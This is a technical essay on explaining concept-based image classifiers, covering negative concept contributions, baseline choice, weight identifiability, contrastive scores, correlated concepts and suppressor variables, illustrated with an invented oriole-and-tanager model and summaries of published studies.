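Using fewer concepts does not necessarily help. *VLG-CBM* restricted the older method to an average of five concepts per class, and four of the top five concepts for this photograph were still negated. The largest contribution, from "NOT a brown and white color scheme", rose to 2.39.

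One possible reason for the gap between the methods is how common each concept is in the training labels. If a yes-or-no concept is present in half of the images, its standardised value is +1 when present and −1 when absent, so presence and absence can make contributions of equal size. If it is present in only 1 per cent of images, the values are about +9.9 and −0.1. The detector's labels are mostly negative, so absent concepts may have activations too close to zero to reach the top five. The newer model could then have weights for the same absences but show them less often.

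The count also gives every top-five entry equal weight, however small its contribution. In an example of negative reasoning from the newer model, "NOT white stripes above the eyes" contributes 0.01 to the score for a Bobolink, while "black v on the back" contributes 4.30.

A negated concept can also make a positive contribution, as all four in the table do. *VLG-CBM* found negative contributions in a different method, LM4CV, which connects every concept to every class. In one example, the top five concepts shown included "long, straight orange bill" at +141.48, while the remaining concepts together contributed −257.02. The paper suggests that irrelevant concepts can contribute negatively in a dense layer like this, while a sparse layer keeps mainly the concepts that support each class.

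### Why negative scores are worth keeping

Neural networks use the absence of concepts, and this sometimes explains their mistakes. Leaving out negative scores would make the charts simpler but hide that use of absence. Some models avoid negative scores by design.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines an encoded absence as a case where adding a concept to the input lowers a neuron's activation. The neuron needs a negative connection to a unit that detects the concept, and something else to activate it when the concept is missing. A label in a linear predictor can work the same way. The weight of −3 makes the Oriole's logit higher without a blue crown than with one, and the other concepts and the bias provide the rest of the score.

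They show how explanations can miss this with a network that decides whether a small image contains a green pixel. The network recognised images without one by using a positive connection from a detector for red and blue pixels and a negative connection from a detector for green. When they applied a standard attribution method to such an image, it highlighted the red and blue pixels but could not highlight a green pixel, because the image had none.

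Their solution, non-target attribution, is to calculate a label's score on images that belong to other labels. When an image contained a green pixel, that pixel had a clear negative score for the "no green" label. The same approach works for the invented bird model. Blue crown contributes −0.3 to the Oriole logit in an oriole photograph and seems unimportant. In a photograph of a bird with a blue crown, it contributes −2.7, which shows how strongly the model uses it to rule out orioles.

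Hesse and colleagues also tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and inserted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 when the patch came from the images that activated the unit least, but only to 2.68 with random patches. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03, compared with 0.16 for random patches. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the activation fell from −0.14 to −0.24, compared with −0.18 for random patches.

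This is good evidence that images can suppress these units, although the experiment selected patches for that effect. The units do not have names, so it is harder to say which concepts are responsible. In the paper's examples, the suppressing patches often came from similar classes. One unit important for recognising Border Collies responded less to parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. That makes sense for fine distinctions, where ruling out a similar breed can be as useful as finding another feature of the right one.

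Their most practical experiment used photographs of skin lesions. In a real dataset of these photographs, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches, and a model can learn to use the patches as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version in which every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did. They then compared three ways of training the model:

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch | Malignant, no patch |
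|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Penalty for using the patch as evidence of "benign" | 96% | 66% | 17% | 88% |
| Penalty also for using it as evidence against "malignant" | 91% | 74% | 43% | 88% |

The figures are percentages of validation images that the model classified correctly. The usual correction, in the second row, discourages the model from using the patch in the "benign" score. But the model could still treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, and it correctly identified only 17 per cent of malignant lesions with a patch. Penalising the patch's negative effect on the "malignant" score raised this to 43 per cent.

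Much of the bias remained after the correction, since adding a patch to malignant images still cut accuracy from 88 to 43 per cent. The paper concludes that its strategy removes the bias because average accuracy on images without patches reached 81 per cent, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data, but accuracy on those images doesn't measure how the model responds to a patch. The experiment makes a stronger case for keeping negative scores than for this correction. A chart of the evidence for "benign" would miss half of the problem, and a chart for "malignant" would reveal it only if it included negative scores.

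Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, give an example where a negative contribution pointed to the cause of a mistake. The image classifier ResNet50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. They calculated how much various animal attributes contributed to the correct label and found that "yellow" had a large negative contribution. When they masked the yellow regions, the classifier changed its answer to indigo bunting. A chart of only the positive contributions would have omitted "yellow", the concept that explained the error.

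Kuroki and Yamasaki calculate these contributions by masking, not by multiplying weight by activation. They find the parts of the network's internal representation that matter most for a concept, mask them one by one, and measure how much the label's probability falls. If it rises, the contribution is negative. Because this method measures the label's probability rather than its logit, yellow may have lowered the bunting's logit, raised the goldfinch's, or both. The example is also a single image, and they note that there are no known correct contributions to check their results against. But masking the yellow regions tested the explanation directly, and the result supported it.

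### Absent, opposed or unimportant

People can read a negative or very short bar as meaning that a concept is absent, counts against the label, or is unimportant. These are separate claims, and none of them follows from the contribution alone.

Whether a concept is absent depends on its activation. A negative contribution can come from a concept that is present, such as a blue crown with a probability of 0.9, or from one that is absent, such as yellow underparts with a logit of −2.2. Interpreting the activation requires knowing its scale, because 0 means something different for a probability, a logit and a standardised value.

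**Whether a concept counts against the label** depends on its weight. When yellow underparts are missing from a photograph, they can contribute −4.4 to the Oriole's logit, even though their presence is evidence for an oriole. Other labels' weights matter too. Blue crown counts equally against the Oriole and the Tanager, so it does not help the model choose between them.

**A concept's importance** depends on how much the score would change if its activation changed. With probabilities, a concept can have a small contribution despite a large weight, as the blue crown does. With logits, a small contribution can mean that the encoder's probability is close to 0.5. When the joint model of Furby and colleagues misidentified the Herring Gull, it gave a multi-coloured back a probability of 0.57, which is a logit of only about 0.3. The relevancy was −0.0152, one of the smaller scores in the table,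 but the concept had the largest share, at 7.567 per cent. If the probability had been 0.95, the logit, and therefore the contribution, would have been about ten times as large.

A chart can prevent most of these mistakes by showing the activation and the weight next to each contribution. For the blue crown, it would show a probability of 0.1, a weight of −3 and a contribution of −0.3. A reader could then see that the crown is probably absent, that it would count against an oriole if present, and that the model does not ignore it even though its bar is small.

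## What can change a score without changing any prediction?

Rewriting "blue crown" as "no blue crown" raised that concept's contribution from −0.3 to +2.7 without changing any prediction. Many combinations of activations, weights and biases produce the same probabilities, and a contribution depends on which combination the model uses. Part of a contribution can therefore be an arbitrary result of how someone coded the concepts or trained the label predictor.

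### Moving the zero point

Subtract a number m_j from every activation of concept j, and add w_kj m_j to the bias of each label k. The two changes cancel:

w_kj (c_j − m_j) + (b_k + w_kj m_j) = w_kj c_j + b_k

Each photograph's logits stay the same, but the concept's contribution is now w_kj (c_j − m_j), where m_j is the baseline. Suppose the four concepts in the bird model have average activations of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 over the training images. The table shows the Oriole's terms with these averages as the baseline and with three other baselines.

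| Concept | Baseline 0 | Training mean | Baseline 0.5 | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Striped wing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Grey bill | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Blue crown | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| **Class logit** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

With a baseline of 0, the blue crown is the only concept that lowers the Oriole's logit. With the training mean as the baseline, it makes the second-largest positive contribution to that logit.

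Each column compares the photograph with a different imaginary bird. A baseline of 0 is a bird with none of the four features, and a baseline of 1 is a bird that certainly has them all. The training mean, which Shapley values can also use as their baseline, is an average bird. All of these are reasonable, but a reader needs to know which one a chart uses. The training mean depends on the training photographs, so if blue crowns were rare in them and had an average activation of 0.05, the crown's contribution would be −0.15 instead of +0.9.

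The choice can be hidden in the way a programmer codes the concepts. Some models use 0 for absent and 1 for present, while others use −1 and +1. To switch from the first coding to the second, replace each activation c with 2c − 1, halve its weight and adjust the bias. The contribution becomes

(w/2) × (2c − 1) = w (c − 0.5)

which is the column for a baseline of 0.5. A blue crown that is certainly absent contributes nothing to the Oriole under the first coding and +1.5 under the second.

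Halving the weight here doesn't change the contribution, because it only reflects a change of units, as in the earlier horsepower formula. The standardised contributions of Oikarinen and colleagues are therefore ordinary contributions measured from the training mean.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested how shifting the input values affects saliency methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a prediction. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with pixel values from −1 to 0. They kept the weights and changed the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks gave the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent.

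The saliency maps still differed for LRP and for gradient times input. With a baseline of zero, they also differed for integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Zero is the darkest pixel value in the first coding and the brightest in the second, so the baseline was a black image in one and a white image in the other. For a single linear layer, all three methods give weight times activation, so concept contributions have the same weakness.

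When every pixel value was shifted by the same amount, integrated gradients gave matching maps if the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifted equally. But when Kindermans and colleagues instead added a checkered pattern to every image, this baseline failed too, and the pattern appeared in the maps. They suggest normalising the data, but warn that this does not protect against every transformation. For concept activations, subtracting the training mean removes any constant shift, because a number added to every activation is also added to the mean.

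Gradients alone gave the same map for both networks. In a linear label predictor, the gradient of a logit is the weight, which a shift does not change. But weights can change in other ways without affecting the predictions, so they are not necessarily safer to report.

### Adding the same number to every label's weight

Add a number a to concept j's weight for every label. Each logit then rises by the same amount, a c_j, and softmax cancels it:

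e^(z_k + a c_j) / Σ_l e^(z_l + a c_j) = e^(z_k) / Σ_l e^(z_l)

In the bird model, blue crown has a weight of −3 for both labels. Adding 3 to each makes both weights zero, so the concept contributes nothing. The logits rise from 3.0 and 2.25 to 3.3 and 2.55, but the Oriole's probability stays at 68 per cent. Adding 103 instead would give the crown a contribution of +10, by far the largest in the chart, and the probability would still be 68 per cent.

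Statisticians call this an identifiability problem because the data cannot determine the weights. Powers, Hastie and Tibshirani (2017) describe it in *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes*, for a model that predicts nine outcomes in baseball, from strikeouts to home runs. For every choice of weights, infinitely many others fit any data equally well.

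*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading contributions can look in models where each feature's contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. In these models, adding the same curve to a feature's contribution for every class leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper plots six versions of one model with three classes and a single feature. The three curves all rise in one version, all fall in another and oscillate in a third. All six versions make identical predictions, in which one class becomes more probable as the feature increases and the other two become less probable.

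### Contrastive contributions

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For two labels a and b,

p_a / p_b = e^(z_a − z_b)

and the difference splits into one term per concept:

z_a − z_b = Σ_j (w_aj − w_bj) c_j + (b_a − b_b)

The term (w_aj − w_bj) c_j is concept j's contrastive contribution. A number added to both weights disappears in the subtraction.

| Concept | Oriole | Tanager | Oriole minus Tanager |
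|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 1.8 | 2.25 | −0.45 |
| Striped wing | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Grey bill | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Blue crown | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **2.25** | **0.75** |

Yellow underparts makes the largest contribution to the Oriole's logit, but it favours the Tanager, so removing it raised the Oriole's probability in the first example. The striped wing is the only concept that favours the Oriole.

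With more than two labels, the analyst has to choose what to compare a label with. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes three options. Mean contrast subtracts the average contribution to all the other labels, and max contrast subtracts the contribution to the strongest competing label. Weighted contrast, the method the paper proposes, subtracts an average over the other labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

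To see the difference, add a third label to the model, Bluebird, with weights of −1, 0, 0.5 and 2 and a bias of 0.4. Its logit for the photograph is 0, which gives it a probability of about 3 per cent. The Oriole's scores are then:

| Concept | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 1.13 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Striped wing | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Grey bill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
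| Blue crown | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |

Mean contrast makes yellow underparts the best evidence for an Oriole because it gives the unlikely Bluebird as much weight as the Tanager. Max contrast gives the Bluebird no weight, and weighted contrast gives it a little. The weighted contrast score is proportional to the concept's activation times the rate at which the Oriole's probability changes with that activation.

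Wang and Wang tested weighted contrast on image regions instead of named concepts. They trained a network on the CUB bird photographs and selected the images whose second most likely species had a probability above 10 per cent. They made heatmaps of the regions that raise or lower a class score, using GradCAM both in its ordinary form and with weighted contrast. For each map, they kept only the positive or only the negative regions, blurred the rest, and measured how the combined probability of the two leading species was split between them.

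In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code. Each figure is the average share of the species named in its row.

| Regions kept | Share before | Ordinary | Contrastive | Ordinary, repeated | Contrastive, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the first species | 71% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 86% |
| Against the first species | 71% | 44% | 25% | 43% | 27% |
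| For the second species | 29% | 41% | 78% | 46% | 76% |
| Against the second species | 29% | 42% | 14% | 40% | 20% |

In the last two rows, with ordinary GradCAM, the second species' share rose to 41 per cent when the evidence for it was kept and to 42 per cent when the evidence against it was kept. The ordinary map therefore gave almost no information about why the network favoured one species over the other. With the contrastive map, the share moved a long way in the expected direction both times.

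This test favours contrastive methods because it measures the quantity they target. Wang and Wang found that ordinary maps were better at locating the object. Eriksson and colleagues also could not produce heatmaps resembling the published ones, and had to correct an equation from another experiment. But the close match in the table is good evidence that the main effect is real.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already shown this problem in LRP. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals whichever label it was explaining. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for the label "zebra".

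Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, applied the idea to concepts. They used an algorithm to extract ten unnamed visual concepts for each class from an image classifier, then calculated how much each one contributed to the difference between two logits. They used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, which gives the formula above when only a linear layer follows the concepts. One of the beagle concepts strongly favoured "English foxhound" over "beagle". Another was important for beagles in general but did little to separate the two breeds.

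They then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes, which changed the difference between the logits more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over a ranking by ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the scores, because their concepts only approximately reconstruct the network's activations.

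They also split each score into its effects on the two logits, and found that many beagle concepts raised both the beagle and foxhound logits, which they interpret as shared, dog-like evidence. That interpretation is less reliable than the contrastive score, because adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class changes the shared effect without changing any prediction.

### Comparing every label with a reference

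Another common solution is to choose one class as a reference and set all its weights to zero, as *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) explains. With the Tanager as the reference, the Oriole's weights become −0.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, and its contributions are the contrastive ones. This makes the scores well defined, but readers can easily forget that they are comparisons with the reference class.

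Zhang, Tan and colleagues found an example in a model of infant mortality trained on records of US live births in 2011. The model predicted 12 outcomes: survival, ten specific causes of death, and all other causes. With survival as the reference, all 11 curves for the causes of death fell as birthweight rose from 0 to 3 kilograms. A medical expert called the charts misleading and asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death".

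In the model's actual predictions, the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in an accident, and the risk from congenital malformations peaked at a birthweight of about 1.5 kilograms. The charts didn't show these differences because survival becomes much less likely at very low birthweights, so a cause of death can become more likely relative to survival even while its own probability falls.

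To correct the charts, Zhang, Tan and colleagues add the same curve to all 12 outcomes, which leaves the predictions unchanged. They choose this curve so that each outcome's curve rises and falls with its average predicted log-probability, with as few unnecessary jumps as possible. The method also works for multiclass logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear label predictor with softmax.

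### Concepts that sum to one

Some concepts are alternatives, such as the possible colours of a bird's crown. If the encoder gives them probabilities that always add up to 1, we can add a number a to all of their weights for one label and subtract a from that label's bias. The logit stays the same for every photograph:

Σ_j (w_j + a) c_j + (b − a) = Σ_j w_j c_j + b

Contrastive contributions do not solve this problem, because a can be different for each label.

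Suppose the bird model also has concepts for black and brown crowns, each with a weight of 0 for both labels. The table shows what happens for the Oriole when we add 3 to all three crown weights and lower the bias from 0.4 to −2.6.

| Crown | Activation | Training mean | Old weight | Old contribution | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
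| Black | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Brown | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | | **−0.3** | | **2.7** |

The old and new weights describe the same model. With the old weights, a blue crown counts against the Oriole and the other crown colours are irrelevant. With the new weights, black and brown crowns count in its favour and blue is irrelevant.

Even the group's total changes when we measure contributions from zero. When we measure them from the training means, the old contributions are 0.9, 0 and 0, and the new ones are 0, 0.6 and 0.3, so both sets add up to 0.9. The individual scores are still arbitrary, but the group's total is not, because the differences between the activations and their means add up to zero, so a cancels out.

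Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, encountered this problem in a model that grades pain from photographs of sheep's faces. Its concepts are eight states of the ears, eyes and nose, such as a flat, rotated or flipped ear. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán warn that the raw signs of the weights are meaningless because the scores for each detected region add up to 1. They subtract the average weight for each type of region before reporting the weights.

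These are their adjusted weights for the ears:

| Ear | No pain | Moderate pain | Severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.107 | 0.135 | −0.113 |
| Rotated | 0.002 | 0.568 | 0.022 |
| Flipped | −0.109 | −0.702 | 0.091 |

Compared with rotated ears, flat ears, which are the relaxed state, favor "no pain" over "moderate pain". Seeing this requires comparing both the ear positions and the labels. Flat ears have the largest weight in the "no pain" column (0.107), but their weight for moderate pain is slightly larger (0.135), so their row alone would suggest that relaxed ears are a sign of moderate pain. Changing an ear from fully rotated to fully flat changes the difference between the "no pain" and "moderate pain" logits by (0.107 − 0.135) − (0.002 − 0.568) = +0.538, which multiplies the odds of no pain against moderate pain by about 1.7.

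The scores sum to exactly one only when the model detects a single region of each type. If it detects two ears, it keeps the higher score for each state. For example, if one ear scores 0.9 for flat and 0.1 for flipped, and the other scores 0.2 and 0.8, the model uses 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 1.7. For that photograph, adding a constant to the ear weights and subtracting it from the bias would change the logits. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán's warning therefore applies exactly to some photographs and only approximately to others. Concepts that are merely correlated never allow an exact exchange of this kind.

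### How training settles on one set of weights

When different weights make the same predictions, the data can't determine which of them the model learns. Many models add a penalty for large weights, and *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a statistical model for ranking AI systems, points out that the penalty then determines which weights the model learns.

A squared penalty is the sum of the squared weights. If we add the same number to a concept's weight for every label, the penalty is smallest when that number is minus the average weight, so the concept's weights sum to zero across the labels. *Binned multinomial logistic regression for integrative cell type annotation* (2021) notes that both of its penalties have this effect. In the bird model, the weights for yellow underparts would become −0.25 for the Oriole and +0.25 for the Tanager, and the blue crown's weights would both be zero. The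 Oriole's contributions would be −0.225, 0.6, 0 and 0, half the contrastive ones. With more labels, each contribution becomes a comparison with the average label.

Among sets of weights that give the same predictions, a penalty on absolute values is instead smallest when each concept's median weight across the labels is zero. Oikarinen and colleagues use a penalty that is almost entirely of this kind. Their bird model has 211 concepts but only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per species, so a typical concept has a weight of zero for most species. A positive weight therefore means that the concept supports that species more than most others.

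Without a penalty, a concept's contribution can depend on the random starting weights. At each step of ordinary gradient descent, the changes to a concept's weights sum to zero across the labels, because the predicted probabilities and the true labels both add up to 1. The sum of the weights therefore stays at its random starting value. Two training runs could reach identical predictions but give the blue crown different contributions.

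### A score that survives

We can combine the corrections into one score. For labels a and b and a group of concepts G, it is

Σ_(j in G) (w_aj − w_bj) (c_j − m_j)

A concept that does not depend on any others forms its own group. Rescaling an activation does not change this score, and neither does adding the same number to a concept's weight for every label. Adding the same number to every weight in a group also leaves the score unchanged, provided that the group's activations and baselines have the same sum. Shifting the activations does not change the score if the baseline shifts with them, which happens automatically when the baseline is the training mean but not when it is fixed at zero.

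For the Oriole against the Tanager, measured from the training means, the scores are −0.3 for yellow underparts, 0.45 for the striped wing, 0 for the grey bill and 0 for the three crown colours together. The remaining 0.6 is the difference between the two logits for an average bird. The model would therefore give an average bird a 65 per cent probability of being an Oriole, and the four features in this photograph raise it only to 68 per cent.

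## What happens when concepts are correlated?

The score at the end of the previous section still depends on the model's weights, and a concept's weight depends on which other concepts the model includes. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) describes a weight as the effect of a one-unit change in one variable while the others stay fixed. This effect is easy to interpret when concepts vary independently, but many bird concepts occur together. For example, a bird with yellow underparts usually has a yellow belly too. The weight for "yellow belly" is the effect of making the belly yellower without changing the underparts, and it can have the opposite sign to the association between "yellow belly" and the label.

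### A negative weight for a concept that goes with the label

The effect is easy to calculate for linear regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error of a numerical prediction. Suppose the label is 1 for an Oriole and 0 for any other bird, and the only concepts are yellow underparts and yellow belly. We standardise all three variables. The two concepts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Their correlations with the label are 0.6 for yellow underparts and 0.4 for yellow belly, so both concepts tend to be stronger in Orioles.

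*Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* gives the formulas for the two weights. With r_1 and r_2 for the concepts' correlations with the label, and r_12 for their correlation with each other, they are

w_1 = (r_1 − r_2 r_12) / (1 − r_12²) = (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9) / 0.19 = 1.26

w_2 = (r_2 − r_1 r_12) / (1 − r_12²) = (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.19 = −0.74

The negative sign comes from the second numerator. If the belly added no information about the label beyond what the underparts provide, its correlation with the label would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Its actual correlation is only 0.4, so the regression gives it a negative weight.

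The belly's negative weight is consistent with its positive correlation with the label. In photographs where the belly is one standard deviation yellower than average, the underparts are on average 0.9 standard deviations yellower. The underparts therefore add 1.26 × 0.9 ≈ 1.14 to the prediction, and the belly subtracts 0.74. The total is +0.40, which equals that correlation. Statistical Horizons' *when do suppressor effects occur* uses the same relationship to explain why a weight can exceed its variable's own correlation with the outcome, as the underparts' weight of 1.26 does here.

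For an Oriole with an activation of 1.5 for both concepts, the contributions are +1.89 for the underparts and −1.11 for the belly. A reader would probably conclude that a yellow belly is evidence against an Oriole, although Orioles have yellower bellies than the other birds. The contribution describes the model correctly, because lowering only the belly's activation to 0 would raise the prediction by 1.11. But few real birds have that combination of activations. The part of the belly's activation that cannot be predicted from the underparts has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so a belly activation of 0 would be about three of those standard deviations below its expected value.

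Strong correlation also makes the weights unstable, because dividing by 0.19 multiplies any small change in the numerator by about five. If the belly's correlation with the label were 0.55 instead of 0.4, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.05, and neither would be negative.

A penalty on large weights can also remove the negative sign. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the regression's loss changes the weights to 0.75 and −0.25, and adding 0.5 times the sum changes them to 0.38 and 0.04. Unlike the penalties in the previous section, which were used to choose between sets of weights with identical predictions, these change the predictions. The share of the label's variance that the model explains falls from 46 per cent without a penalty to 41 and then 31. The sign of the belly's contribution therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which the programmer chooses.

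### Dividing up the explained variance

Statisticians have proposed many ways to measure the relative importance of correlated variables. Several of them divide up R², the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains. For two standardised concepts it is

R² = w_1² + w_2² + 2 w_1 w_2 r_12 = 1.60 + 0.54 − 1.68 = 0.46

The first two terms belong to one concept each, but the last belongs to both. If the concepts were uncorrelated, the last term would be zero and the division would be obvious.

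Hoffman proposed Pratt's measure in 1960, and Pratt later justified it with a set of axioms. It multiplies each concept's weight by the concept's correlation with the label. The products are 0.758 for the underparts and −0.295 for the belly. They add up to R², so dividing each by R² gives shares of 164 and −64 per cent.

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold instead proposed adding the variables to the regression one at a time and recording how much each one increases R². The increase depends on the order, so their method, known as LMG, averages over every possible order:

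| Order of entry | Gain from underparts | Gain from belly |
|---|---|---|
| Underparts first | 0.360 | 0.103 |
| Belly first | 0.303 | 0.160 |
| **Average** | **0.332** | **0.132** |
| **Share of R²** | **72%** | **28%** |

A formula in Grömping (2007), *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, shows where the two measures differ. With two variables, both measures give each variable its own squared term and half of the shared term. LMG then transfers some of the total from the variable with the larger squared weight to the other one. Here the transfer is 0.426, which raises the belly's score from −0.295 to +0.132.

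In the next table, the correlations with the label stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and only the correlation between the concepts changes. Each cell lists the value for the underparts first and the belly second.

| Correlation between concepts | Weights | Pratt's shares | LMG shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.40 | 69%, 31% | 69%, 31% |
| 1/2 | 0.53, 0.13 | 86%, 14% | 77%, 23% |
| 2/3 | 0.60, 0 | 100%, 0% | 78%, 22% |
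| 0.8 | 0.78, −0.22 | 124%, −24% | 76%, 24% |
| 0.9 | 1.26, −0.74 | 164%, −64% | 72%, 28% |

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a share of −64 per cent makes sense. Grömping considers it essential that shares of variance are never negative, and rejects Pratt's measure for that reason. Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo (1998) defend the measure in *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression*, and show that large negative shares occur only when the explanatory variables are strongly correlated. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018) reply to Grömping in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*, arguing that, of the measures in Grömping's review, only Pratt's combines a theoretically based definition of importance with a simple method of estimation.

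According to *A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies*, Pratt also had an answer, which was that a negative share means removing the variable's effect would increase the variance of the outcome. In the example, the variance of the predictions does rise, from 0.46 to 1.60, if we delete the belly's term and leave the underparts' weight at 1.26.

The negative share shows that the belly's term cancels much of the underparts' term, but it isn't a share in the everyday sense, and a pie chart could not show it. The two sides of the dispute are also closer than they seem. According to Grömping's review, the measure's current advocates treat negative shares as abnormal and advise finding their cause before drawing conclusions.

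LMG can give a share to a concept that the model ignores. When the correlation between the concepts is 2/3, the belly's weight is exactly zero, yet LMG gives it 22 per cent. Some statisticians regard this as a fault, but Grömping argues that whether it is one depends on the purpose. A variable that affects the outcome only through the other variables in the regression has a weight of zero, even though it is a cause. The same regression can also arise when the zero-weight variable has no effect at all. A share of zero could therefore mislead someone deciding where to intervene, but it is the right answer for someone who only wants good predictions and already has the other variables.

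These measures need adapting for classifiers, because R² applies to numerical predictions. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) extends LMG, which is the Shapley value of R², to logistic regression and related models. It replaces R² with a measure of fit that is 0 for a model without variables, never falls when a variable is added, and cannot exceed 1. These properties keep every variable's share non-negative and make the shares add up to the model's total fit.

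The amount of computation is a larger obstacle. LMG fits a separate model for every subset of the variables, so ten variables need 1,024 models, and the 112 bird concepts would need about 5 × 10³³. Without an approximation, LMG is practical only for small sets of concepts. It also describes a whole dataset and many refitted models, so it cannot explain the prediction for one photograph or replace a chart of contributions.

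### Suppressors

In the example so far, both concepts were associated with the label. A variable can also earn a large weight without any such association. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two measurements of brain activity. The first contains the signal of interest and some noise, such as a heartbeat. The second contains only the noise:

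x_1 = signal + noise

x_2 = noise

x_1 − x_2 = signal

The best weights are therefore 1 and −1. The second measurement is a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the label but gets a weight because it cancels the noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

The same thing could happen in a bird model. Suppose evening light makes every bird look yellower, and the model has concepts for both evening light and yellow underparts. Evening light is equally common in photographs of Orioles and of other birds. In one photograph, the light raises the activation for yellow underparts from 0.6 to 0.9, and the activation for evening light is 0.3. With weights of 1 and −1, the model recovers the correct value, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. But a chart would show a contribution of −0.3 from evening light, which could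 wrongly suggest that evening light is less common in photographs of Orioles.

A suppressor's weight can also be positive and larger than that of the informative variable. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first of two measurements had a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second had a correlation of 0.04, which was only sampling noise. The best linear classifier gave the second measurement twice the weight of the first, which raised the correlation between the classifier's output and the label to 0.92. Neither the size nor the sign of the second measurement's weight showed that it was uninformative on its own.

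Their remedy is to calculate a pattern instead of reading the weights. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and that output:

pattern_j = Cov(c_j, z)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. In the noise-cancelling example, the output is the pure signal, which has no covariance with the noise, so the suppressor gets zero. In the regression on yellow underparts and belly, the belly gets 1.26 × 0.9 − 0.74 = +0.40, which now has the same sign as the belly's association with the label. For a concept model, the calculation needs only the activations and class logits for a set of photographs.

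Patterns can mislead in the opposite direction. When the correlation between the concepts is 2/3, the belly's weight is zero, so changing its activation has no effect on the prediction. But its pattern is still 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40, so someone who took the pattern for a description of the model's calculation would wrongly think that the model used the belly.

### Which attribution methods give a suppressor a score

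Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested this on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. They put a signal related to the label in the two left corners and a distracting pattern in the two upper corners. The upper right corner therefore contained nothing related to the label, but a classifier could use it to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at several signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and checked which pixels each attribution method highlighted.

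When the signal was strongest, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but many of the methods still highlighted the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These methods included LRP, the weights themselves, and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. LRP and two methods based on shuffling a pixel's values gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right.

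The study also measured how well each method ranked the signal pixels above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and the shuffling methods levelled off at about 0.6, LRP did moderately well, and patterns came close to 1. Patterns were expected to score well, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the label, which is what a pattern measures. The poor scores are more informative, because people often read the other methods' maps as showing such associations. Patterns also had a weakness in explaining individual predictions. In the example shown, the maps from the two best methods barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain.

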